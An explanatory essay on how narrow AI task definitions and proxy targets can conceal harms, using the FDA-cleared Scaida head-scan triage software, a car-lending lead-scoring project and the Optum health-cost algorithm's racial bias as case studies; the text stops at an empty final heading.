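# Why developers define AI tasks narrowly and what risks that choice hides

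## What a task definition is and who sets it

An AI task definition states what a system takes in, what it puts out, who it works for and where, and how its developers score success. Developers need one before they can test the system, because a test compares an output with a right answer, and somebody has to decide what counts as right. That decision also determines what the test leaves out. Developers often define the task narrowly, for reasons that range from the data they have to the law that covers their product. A system can then pass its tests while causing harm that the tests don't measure.

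One example is Scaida BrainCT-ICH, software from the Canadian company mlHealth 360 that analyses CT scans of the head and flags those that may show an intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for sale in November 2025 and published a summary of the company's claim and how the company tested it. The table lists each part of the task definition and some of what that part excludes.

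| Part | In the head-scan software | Left outside |
|---|---|---|
| Input | CT scans of the head, taken without contrast dye | Other kinds of scan; the patient's symptoms and history |
| Output | A flag for suspected bleeding, or no flag | The type of bleeding; any other abnormality on the scan |
| Target variable (the recorded quantity the model has to predict) | Bleeding present or absent, as neuroradiologists labelled the scans | Bleeds the neuroradiologists missed; how the patient fared |
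| Population | Adults aged 22 and over | Children and younger adults |
| User | Trained radiologists | Anyone else who might act on the flag |
| Setting | The list of scans waiting to be read, alongside normal care | Use as a diagnosis |
| Score | Sensitivity and specificity on 294 past scans | Time to treatment; harm to patients |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The software had a sensitivity of 0.867 and a specificity of 0.887. Of the 294 scans, 188 (63.9%) showed bleeding. The software missed about 25 of these and raised false alarms on about 12 of the other 106.

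### What the score can register

Those two figures capture only two kinds of error, missed bleeds and false alarms. If a scan shows a tumor but no blood and the software flags nothing, the test counts that as a success. If a bleed is so faint that all three neuroradiologists who labelled the test scans overlook it, the test counts a missed bleed as correct and a correct flag as a mistake. Passi and Barocas (2019) make the general point in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that when the training data and the test data contain the same labelling errors, nobody can tell from the test when the model is wrong.

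An average can also hide poor performance on one type of case. The summary gives one sensitivity for all five types of bleeding covered, and one of those types, epidural hemorrhage, made up only 7.4% of the bleeds in the test set. The software could miss half the epidural hemorrhages and its overall sensitivity would drop by only a few percentage points.

Flagging one patient's scan moves it forward in the reading queue, which may delay another patient's. FDA listed this risk in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the rule for this type of product. Sensitivity and specificity don't measure this delay because they score each scan separately, and the software may have classified the delayed patient's scan correctly. The rule also calls for evidence of effective triage, such as a shorter time to review. The Scaida summary reports accuracy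 but no reading times.

The setting matters even for the errors that do count. Nearly two in three test scans showed bleeding, and more than nine in ten flags were correct. In a hospital that scans many people as a precaution, only one scan in ten might show bleeding. With the same sensitivity and specificity, fewer than half the flags would then be correct.

Two products that appear to do the same job can also have different task definitions. Brainomix 360 Triage ICH, which FDA cleared in 2023, scored slightly higher than Scaida, with about 89% sensitivity and 91% specificity on 341 scans, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics republishes. But its maker excludes bleeding confined to the space around the brain (isolated subarachnoid hemorrhage), patients who have had recent neurosurgery, and scans from any manufacturer except GE and Philips. Scaida's definition includes subarachnoid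 bleeding, and over a third of its test scans came from Toshiba machines. A buyer who compared only the percentages would be comparing performance on different tasks.

### Who writes it

The maker writes most of the definition, but rarely from scratch. In 2017, Viz.ai asked FDA to classify its scan-notification software. FDA created a category for products that alert clinicians to urgent images without marking a location on the image or removing any case from the reading queue. Later products must fit that description to take the same route to market. When mlHealth 360 applied, it compared its software with an existing product and reported that both had the same intended use, users and patient population.

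Regulators call the maker's stated use of a system its "intended purpose", or "intended use" in US law, and it determines which rules and tests apply. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same article defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose, so a provider who narrows the purpose also narrows what legally counts as performing well. The Act also takes account of some uses beyond the stated purpose, which it calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

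US regulators judge a product's intended use by the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. Under *Meaning of intended uses*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), advertising, spoken statements and the product's design can all serve as evidence of that intent. A company therefore takes a risk if it states a narrow purpose on the label but advertises a broader one.

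Inside companies, managers and data scientists negotiate what a model should predict. For academic tests, the researchers who assemble the questions define the task, often years before anyone builds the systems that will answer them.

### Proxies and construct validity

A hospital presumably wants the head-scan software to help people who are bleeding get treated earlier. Old scans can't show whether it would, so the company measured the software's agreement with neuroradiologists. A proxy is a measurable substitute for the actual goal, like this one.

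*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social scientists' long-standing vocabulary for proxies to computing. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. To measure it, a researcher picks something observable and assumes a relationship between the two. The crudest way to measure socioeconomic status is to assume that it equals income, which puts a wealthy artist with low earnings near the bottom. Many US school districts measure teachers' effectiveness by changes in pupils' test scores. On that measure, one respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

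Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it. High predictive accuracy doesn't establish it, because a model can predict a bad proxy very well. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, although police arrest some innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest. COMPAS would probably agree with another tool built on arrests, but that wouldn't show that it is valid, because both tools would share this flaw.

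Checks for discrimination can fail in the same way. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who uses past salary to measure employee quality and so carries forward any unfairness in those salaries. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that fairness criteria based on the target variable become meaningless or misleading when the target itself is discriminatory. To find that discrimination, an auditor would first have to question how the target was defined.

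### Why the task gets narrower

Commercial pressure favours tasks that use data a company already has. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff, cannot easily measure personability, and settles for predicting sales figures, which the company already tracks. Recording a better outcome would take time and money, and the company may be unwilling to wait. A narrow task also yields a claim that fits in an announcement. When mlHealth 360 publicised its clearance, the company cited 87% sensitivity, 89% specificity and an average processing time of 5.97 seconds, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. It would have needed a different and much slower kind of study to claim that patients did better.

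Regulation also encourages narrow definitions, because a modest claim generally needs less evidence. FDA puts scan-notification software in its middle risk class, whereas a new type of device goes by default into the highest class, which requires full premarket approval. mlHealth 360 claimed only that its product flags scans, and showed that it was substantially equivalent to one already on sale (a route called 510(k) clearance). It could therefore rely on past scans and run no clinical tests. In the EU, most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, and CEE Legal Matters, a legal trade publication, observed that where the burden falls may depend largely on the stated purpose.

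Benchmarks also push developers to define tasks narrowly. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe each one as a task and a metric that together represent some broader phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, for instance, exact answers to grade-school word problems represent multi-step mathematical reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues write that benchmarks help determine which improvements researchers regard as useful and set the direction of later work. Benchmarks have this influence because a higher score on a shared test is a publishable result that reviewers can grasp quickly, while a careful account of where a model helps and where it doesn't is harder to rank. It is reasonable to infer that scores also help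 sell models, since a customer who cannot try ten systems can still compare their scores.

### The case for narrow definitions

The strongest advantage of a narrow definition is that a bounded claim can turn out to be false. Before its test, mlHealth 360 set a pass mark: the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The lower end for sensitivity was 81.1%. Recalculating the interval from the case counts shows that two more missed bleeds would have put that figure just under 80%, and the product would have failed. A promise to "improve emergency care" can't fail like that, because its maker can point to some benefit whatever happens. A precise definition also lets a sceptic check the claim, for example by running the software on scans from a fourth hospital and comparing the results.

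Task boundaries also make it possible to assign responsibility. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, in the Commission's text, anyone who changes the purpose of a system already on the market in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties for it. The original provider must still help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to become high-risk. Similarly, US rules require a distributor who intends a device for a new use to supply adequate labelling for that use. Both rules work only if the original maker has stated what the product is for.

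Once a boundary exists, an authority can forbid people to cross it. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties will take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of Article 26.

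A stated boundary may not affect what people do. Under the US rule on intended uses, a firm's knowledge that doctors use its cleared device for something else does not by itself show that the firm intends that use, so that knowledge alone does not oblige the firm to support it. Some systems barely have a boundary. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose can be harder to discern for general-purpose systems and for agents that carry out tasks on their own.

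The narrow definition of the head-scan software's task handles missed bleeds better than it handles delays. If the software misses a bleed, there is a safeguard, because a radiologist is still responsible for reading the full scan. If its flags delay another patient's scan, the accuracy score stays the same, and the hospital will learn of the delay only if it tracks reading times for the whole queue. Whether a narrow definition limits risk or only limits what people look at depends largely on whether the system's users stay within the definition and whether anyone measures what happens outside it.

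## Choosing what to predict in car lending and patient care

The head-scan software had an obvious target, because a scan either shows bleeding or it doesn't. But a company that wants to find good customers, or the patients who most need help, has to choose a proxy. Researchers have followed that choice closely in two commercial projects, in car finance and health care.

### From good leads to a credit score of 500

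Passi and Barocas drew on six months of fieldwork in 2017 at a large US e-commerce company that they call DataVector, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A DataVector subsidiary, CarCorp (also a pseudonym), sold car dealers "leads", the names and details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had a low credit score or little credit history. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

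Nobody had defined the quality of a lead. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer stocked the car the person wanted. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they equated quality with the likelihood that the dealer could finance the purchase. This definition reflected the dealer's interests. It left out the interest rate and the borrower's ability to keep up with the payments, which might matter more to the borrower.

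Dealers have different approval processes, so a person one dealer rejects may get a loan from another. The team therefore planned to match each person with the dealers most likely to finance them. Almost everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer. But the model would have learned from dealers' past decisions, so if dealers had unfairly rejected certain kinds of applicants, the model would have sent dealers fewer applicants like them.

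The team didn't have the data for this plan. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017 but seldom learned which ones ended in a loan, because dealers had little reason to report back. The data scientists urged managers to start collecting dealers' decisions. In the meantime, both sides looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

CarCorp's developers chose to predict credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act barred the company from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. A model that learned to predict those ranges could fill them in for the rest. The model would now estimate how creditworthy a person looked in general, so borrowers would no longer benefit if a particular dealer was willing to overlook a poor score.

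The ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped, so one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. CarCorp's business analysts suggested simplifying the problem. Market research and word of mouth indicated that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the model could sort people by whether they scored above or below 500. People below 500 might then never reach a dealer, even if dealers had lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas point out that the cutoff could also help by sending dealers people they would previously have passed over. They don't think either version is obviously fairer, because matching gives each borrower a better chance of a loan, while the cutoff does more to counter dealers' existing biases.

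Even this simplified target proved too hard to predict. Many people fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cutoff, and the models did little better than chance on them. Free tax data for each zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it first, and decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project. Its effects on borrowers are therefore hypothetical, and the case is useful mainly as a record of how the target changed.

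Each change had a practical reason, such as missing data, a legal barrier or mismatched ranges. Passi and Barocas report that nobody on the project explicitly debated the ethics of any change. When the project stopped, a business analyst explained that the team couldn't tell who scored above 500 because people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no dataset captures. The original question of what makes a good lead no longer came up.

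### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar habits elsewhere. They interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, for about an hour each. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand. The interviewees usually began with data that somebody had collected for another purpose, and they weighed five criteria when choosing a target:

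- validity: whether the target captures what the team wants to measure;
- simplicity: how easily the team can explain and maintain it;
- predictability: how accurately a model can predict it;
- portability: how easily other institutions or regions can use it;
- resource requirements: what it takes to build and keep running.

When a target failed on one of these, teams often swapped it for another. One interviewee predicting health complications from diabetes first chose a cardiovascular outcome. It was hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already in the data. The relationship was so strong that the model may have been predicting something close to its own inputs. The interviewee accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic.

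Interviewees often relaxed the validity criterion when that made a project simpler or cheaper. Validity has no single number comparable to the score for predictive performance, for which one interviewee used a fixed cutoff of 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In one clear exception, a developer dropped a project over a validity problem. The model, which flagged celiac disease, predicted test results well, but the developer realised that doctors had only tested patients who already looked ill, while the model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic. This flaw was not visible in the accuracy score, and the developer found no way round it.

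Guerdan and colleagues would let teams improvise in this way rather than make them fix their target before they see the data. One interviewee, who worked on maths tutoring software, needed to know which pupils were poor readers but had reading test scores from only a few schools. A colleague's work gave them the idea of using pupils' performance on an early lesson as a stand-in, and the team checked this against the scores it had. The researchers suggest that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start, so that they can't accept less valid targets as they go. The study describes these habits but can't show how common they are, because the researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and relied on people's accounts of their own work.

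Modern tools let a team try out a new target almost at once. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how people choose targets with such tools in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*. They gave 48 students with some training in machine learning the data from a survey of college students during the COVID-19 pandemic, and asked them to find a target that would identify respondents whose academic performance or mental health had suffered. Participants could use one of ten survey outcomes or combine two, which gave 55 options. For each option they tried, the software trained a model and reported its sensitivity. One version of the software offered no recommendations, while the other three ranked the options by relevance to the goal, model performance, or both.

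Participants who got no recommendations, or got them ranked by performance, chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. Those without recommendations tended to start with relevant targets and move towards ones that performed better. Participants who saw a relevance score chose targets closer to the goal. Yet participants rated their final choices similarly relevant whichever version of the software they had used, so those who had moved away from the goal apparently didn't notice.

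All four versions were fast, so the experiment can't show that speed caused the drift. Professionals might resist the drift better than students because they know more about what makes a model useful, for example that an earlier sepsis warning is worth more. The relevance score was a proxy that compared the wording of the target with the wording of the goal, but Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they used participants' own judgments of relevance. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that when people have two aims and the software puts a number on only one, they tend to favour that one.

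### Why a health algorithm predicted cost

CarCorp's model never worked well enough to use, but a health care product that relied on a similar substitution came to affect millions of patients. Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide which patients to offer it to.

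*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

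Cost was a convenient target because insurers already record it in dollars, whereas health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Sicker patients usually cost more, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. Predicting cost was also the industry's standard test. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms on how well they did it, so a developer who chose a different target would probably have looked worse in that comparison.

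The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with a median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only these cost predictions would have found little sign of bias.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia at any given score. The cost predictions could still be accurate because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference.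 Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, as well as discrimination by doctors and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

In an invented example, Ann and Beth each have four chronic conditions. Ann lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly, so her care costs $3,000 per condition, or $12,000 a year. Beth struggles to get time off work and misses appointments, so her care costs $2,000 per condition, or $8,000 a year. The model correctly predicts that each woman's costs will be unchanged next year.

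| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Predicted cost | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Actual cost | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Prediction error | $0 | $0 |
| Place in the programme, if the threshold is $10,000 | Yes | No |

At $2,000 per condition, Beth would need six conditions to get the same score as Ann. A model that predicted the number of conditions would give them equal scores. Beth's low spending is arguably a reason to enrol her, since the programme could help her get to her appointments.

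### What changed with a different target

To estimate the size of the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. Among patients above the threshold for automatic identification, they replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm could know in advance, so a real replacement algorithm would probably close less of the gap.

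The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
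| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending and more of its patients' illness. Care programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on some other services, such as primary care. Even a hospital that only wanted to save money would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost, which would also have selected more Black patients.

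A difference in the share of Black patients selected doesn't by itself prove that the cost model was unfair. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, warn that comparing selection rates can mislead when groups differ in their needs. Stronger evidence against the model is that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

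Chronic conditions are an imperfect target too. Coots and colleagues note that a model trained on diagnoses can underestimate illness among people with less access to health care, because doctors may never have diagnosed their conditions. Someone like Beth could have an undiagnosed fifth condition. None of the three targets measured how much a patient would gain from the programme. Health systems instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most.

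### The developer's response and later developments

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients with commercial insurance. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested a new target that combined predictions of health and cost, and kept the rest of the model the same. With this target, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

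The developer, UnitedHealth Group's Optum, publicly disputed what the study meant. *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* (Morse) quotes a statement in which Optum welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the researchers' conclusions misleading. The company also criticised how the hospital had used the model. Optum said the cost prediction was one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and the most important was the doctor's knowledge of each patient.

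Optum was right that the model predicted cost well. Its argument about doctors is weaker, at least for this hospital. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors' decisions, along with administrative rules on eligibility, therefore did little to correct the scores.

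New York State's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019. They told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it, Government Technology reported. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that the regulators wrote that state law prohibits insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm. Under that approach, predicting cost accurately would not be a sufficient defence.

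It is less clear what changed for patients. Obermeyer and colleagues said in 2019 that they were working with the developer, unpaid, and hoped to bring better health measures into a future version, but this doesn't establish that hospitals ever received the new target. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), tested two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and reported no racial bias by the definition used in the 2019 study. In 2024, Coots and colleagues still described predicting medical expenses as "a common strategy" for choosing patients, but they cited only the 2019 study for this. Eight large health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the 2019 findings, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

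Researchers have used the case to develop ways of catching such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing the least biased of several prediction targets. Its developers tried it on total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, with a sample of only 1,024 patients. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) treats the care-management score as a prediction of illness and looks for groups of patients for whom it is wrong. On synthetic data from the case, the audit found that errors in some groups offset errors in others, so an overall average could hide them. Both methods need some measure of health to compare with cost, because an auditor with only cost records would conclude that the model had been right about both Ann and Beth.

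## Imaging software cleared to flag one condition

CarCorp and Optum chose their own prediction targets, but a company that sells software for reading medical scans has less freedom. FDA must authorise its product for a stated use, unless the product falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, as some note-taking and wellness tools do. The easiest course is to claim a use that FDA has already allowed for another company's product, as mlHealth 360 did for its head-scan software, Scaida.

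### How a new product relies on an old one

Scaida's product category began with Viz.AI Contact, which alerts a specialist when a brain scan suggests a blocked large artery. FDA authorised it in 2018 through the De Novo route, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. According to FDA, Viz.ai compared the software with two neuroradiologists and presented evidence that it could notify a specialist sooner. Later products with the same intended use can take the easier 510(k) route.

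The 510(k) route is named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The existing product an applicant chooses for comparison is called the predicate device. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted 903 AI devices that FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 877 (97.1%) came through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo.

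Scaida's predicate was InferRead CT Stroke.AI, which also flags suspected bleeding on head scans. In the summary FDA published, mlHealth 360 compared the two products on about two dozen features and marked all but one "same". The exception was that InferRead shows a preview of the image. Several of the features, such as sterility and electrical safety, don't apply to software. Under "algorithm", the company described both products as an "AI algorithm with database of images", which would fit almost any product of this kind.

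InferRead's maker had set the same 80% pass mark as mlHealth 360, according to Innolitics. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) averaged the published results of 12 cleared bleeding tools and found a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 93.4%. Scaida missed about 13% of the bleeds in its test, roughly twice the average. Each company used different scans, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. A 510(k) applicant has to match its predicate, but it can choose one that is no better than average.

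A later device in a chain of predicates can also be cleared without some of the evidence that supported the first. Viz.ai had evidence that specialists heard about patients sooner, whereas mlHealth 360 submitted only accuracy figures. Scaida sends its finding to another company's worklist program, and each hospital decides whether to display the finding, so any time saved would depend on the hospital. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that the 510(k) process lets gaps in evidence spread through chains of predicates.

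Some reliance on earlier products is reasonable. If one alert has been shown to speed up care, an equally accurate alert that reaches the same people in the same way probably will too. The inference is weaker for Scaida, because Viz.ai's evidence was for a different condition and for an alert sent straight to a specialist.

### Why companies claim one condition at a time

The Israeli company Aidoc has built a large range of triage products in small steps. To add blood clots in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) to a product that flagged bleeding in the brain, it filed a new submission with a separate test on 184 scans, according to Innolitics. Its software for brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) originally covered those above 5 mm, but in January 2026 the FDA cleared a version that covers aneurysms of 3 mm or more and accepts a wider range of scans. Aidoc tested that version on 544 scans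 from six US sites, and three senior radiologists provided the correct answers. An online database entry, *K180647 BriefCase*, lists 34 submissions by Aidoc between 2018 and 2026, all successful, the first of which took 142 days.

Each of these steps was fairly cheap because Aidoc could use stored scans and compare the new product with an existing one. A company that wanted to flag every emergency visible on a head scan would need enough labelled examples of each, including the rare ones. Scaida's test included 188 scans with bleeding. To collect as many examples of a condition that appears in one scan in a thousand, a company would need to search about 188,000 scans. If no existing product had such a broad claim, the company would also lack a predicate and have to go through De Novo or full premarket approval.

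Checking for many conditions also makes triage harder. Suppose a product checks for ten conditions with 90% specificity for each, and its errors are independent. A normal scan would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of passing all ten checks, so the software would flag about 65% of normal scans. Keeping that rate near 10% would require about 99% specificity for each condition. Triage works only if most scans stay unflagged, because moving most of them forward would achieve little. Developers therefore have a good clinical reason to start with a few conditions where minutes matter.

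### What the score counts as correct

Suppose a hospital runs a tool that detects bleeding on 1,000 head scans. Fifty show bleeding and another 30 show a different emergency, such as a swelling tumor. The tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its false alarm rate on scans without bleeding is the same whether or not they show another emergency.

| What the scan shows | Scans | Flagged | Not flagged |
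|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 50 | 45 (correct) | 5 (error) |
| A different emergency | 30 | 3 (error) | 27 (correct) |
| Neither | 920 | 92 (error) | 828 (correct) |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 860 |

The tool raises 140 alerts, and 45 of them (32%) are correct. Radiologists can accept that if a false alarm only means reading a normal scan early. The tool leaves 27 of the 30 other emergencies unflagged, and each of these raises its specificity. It flags the other three by mistake, which probably helps those patients but lowers its specificity.

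All 27 patients still get a full reading. Aidoc stresses this kind of safeguard in its aneurysm summary, saying that scans are neither removed from the queue nor "de-prioritized". That is true in the narrow sense that the software never marks a scan as less urgent, but the other scans have to wait when a radiologist opens a flagged one first.

That delay is easy to estimate if every scan takes equally long to read and the software doesn't change reading speed. Reordering the queue then leaves the average wait unchanged, so the total time that flagged patients save equals the total time that everyone else loses. If the 140 flagged scans are each read 30 minutes sooner, the other 860 patients wait a combined 4,200 minutes longer, or about five minutes each. That is trivial for most of them, but it may matter more to the 27 with another emergency and the five whose bleeding the tool missed.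 In a busy period, the delay could be much longer than this average.

### How long other patients wait

Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA built a simulation to estimate these delays. In their simplest case, one radiologist in a moderately busy clinic reads scans that take 30 minutes each on average. Software flags blocked arteries but not subdural hemorrhages (bleeding between the brain and skull). The researchers varied how readily the software raised an alert. Patients with blocked arteries saved the most time when the false-alarm rate was about 20%, but at that rate, patients with subdural bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer. With more false alarms, that delay grew to about 50 minutes, and patients with blocked arteries saved less time.

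In a more complex case, the hospital has one tool for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeding. Patients with either condition save time, but those with subarachnoid hemorrhage, bleeding in the space around the brain, face significant delays. This could happen in a real hospital, because Brainomix excludes isolated subarachnoid bleeding from the stated use of its triage product. When the researchers made the subdural tool less specific, and therefore worse at its defined task, it flagged more subarachnoid bleeds by mistake and those patients began to save time.

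The researchers chose a single radiologist partly because that case shows the largest likely savings and delays, and they had no hospital data to confirm the results for several tools at once. Data from one hospital suggest that the harm can be much smaller. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared 11,252 scans from before and after a US academic medical center introduced Aidoc's lung-clot software. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with clots fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. At nights and weekends it fell by only 2.8 minutes, which could easily be chance. Queues are shorter then, so patients gain less from moving up.

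Clots appeared in 15% of the scans the software was designed to check, but in only 0.3% of all exams the same radiologists read. At its published accuracy, the software would have flagged fewer than one in 200 of all those exams. If each flagged exam moved forward by 22 minutes, the others would be delayed by about six seconds on average. One tool for a rare condition therefore does little harm to the rest of the queue. The risk grows as a hospital adds tools and flags a larger share of its scans. The FDA had cleared more than 87 triage products by the time of the simulation study.

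Most of the hospital study's period with the software fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed how quickly radiologists worked, although the researchers' computer model predicted similar time savings. Earlier studies that Thompson and colleagues cite had mixed results on whether such software saves time. Thompson and colleagues also measured turnaround only for patients with clots, so the six-second figure is an estimate that nobody has checked against actual waits.

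The FDA's rule for these products does little to encourage such checks. In the copy republished by Innolitics, the rule's example of effective triage is "improved time to review of prioritized images", which a company could show without timing any unflagged scans. Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that anyone weighing a triage product's benefits and risks should include patients outside its target group.

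### How often companies test for benefits to patients

Faster reading is a surrogate endpoint, a result measured in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for stronger evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 (2.5%) to registered trials. Twelve devices had posted results, and three had trials that evaluated outcomes such as death, serious illness or the ability to function in daily life. In 28 of the 34 trials (82%), the main endpoint was accuracy or another surrogate. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the registered trials.

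The phrase "3 actually tested on patient outcomes" in the census's title is stronger than the method can support. The researchers found trial registrations through links in FDA's summaries and searched for publications by device name and manufacturer. They could have missed a trial that a hospital ran after clearance, especially if the published article didn't name the product. Companies may also hold unpublished results, and FDA has safety information that it doesn't release. Three is therefore a minimum, but even if the census missed nine out of every ten outcome studies, only about 30 devices would have one.

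Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices they reviewed, or 56%. But "clinical performance study" covers tests on old records as well as trials with patients. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. The public documents didn't give the design of the other 259.

Demanding a trial of death rates for every triage tool would be unreasonable, because saving 20 minutes might prevent so few deaths that a trial would need an enormous number of patients to detect the difference. Comparing waiting times for all urgent scans, flagged or not, would cost much less and answer the main question the accuracy test leaves open.

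### When the advertised claim is broader

Clearance covers only the stated use. Until January 2026, Aidoc's clearance for its aneurysm software would not have supported an advertisement about 3 mm aneurysms, even if the software could already find them. In its clearance letter to mlHealth 360, FDA warned that labelling must be truthful and not misleading, and pointed to a rule against misbranding a product by referring to its clearance.

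Product descriptions for buyers can easily blur the difference between flagging a scan and diagnosing a patient. Hall (2025), reporting Scaida's clearance for the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, wrote that the software "reportedly facilitates timely detection" of bleeding and gave its specificity for "intracranial hemorrhage detection". A hospital manager who reads this might expect the software to act as a second reader that catches bleeds a radiologist would overlook, but mlHealth 360 didn't test whether radiologists find more bleeds with the software than without it. Hall's wording doesn't show that the company broke any rule.

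### What recalls can reveal

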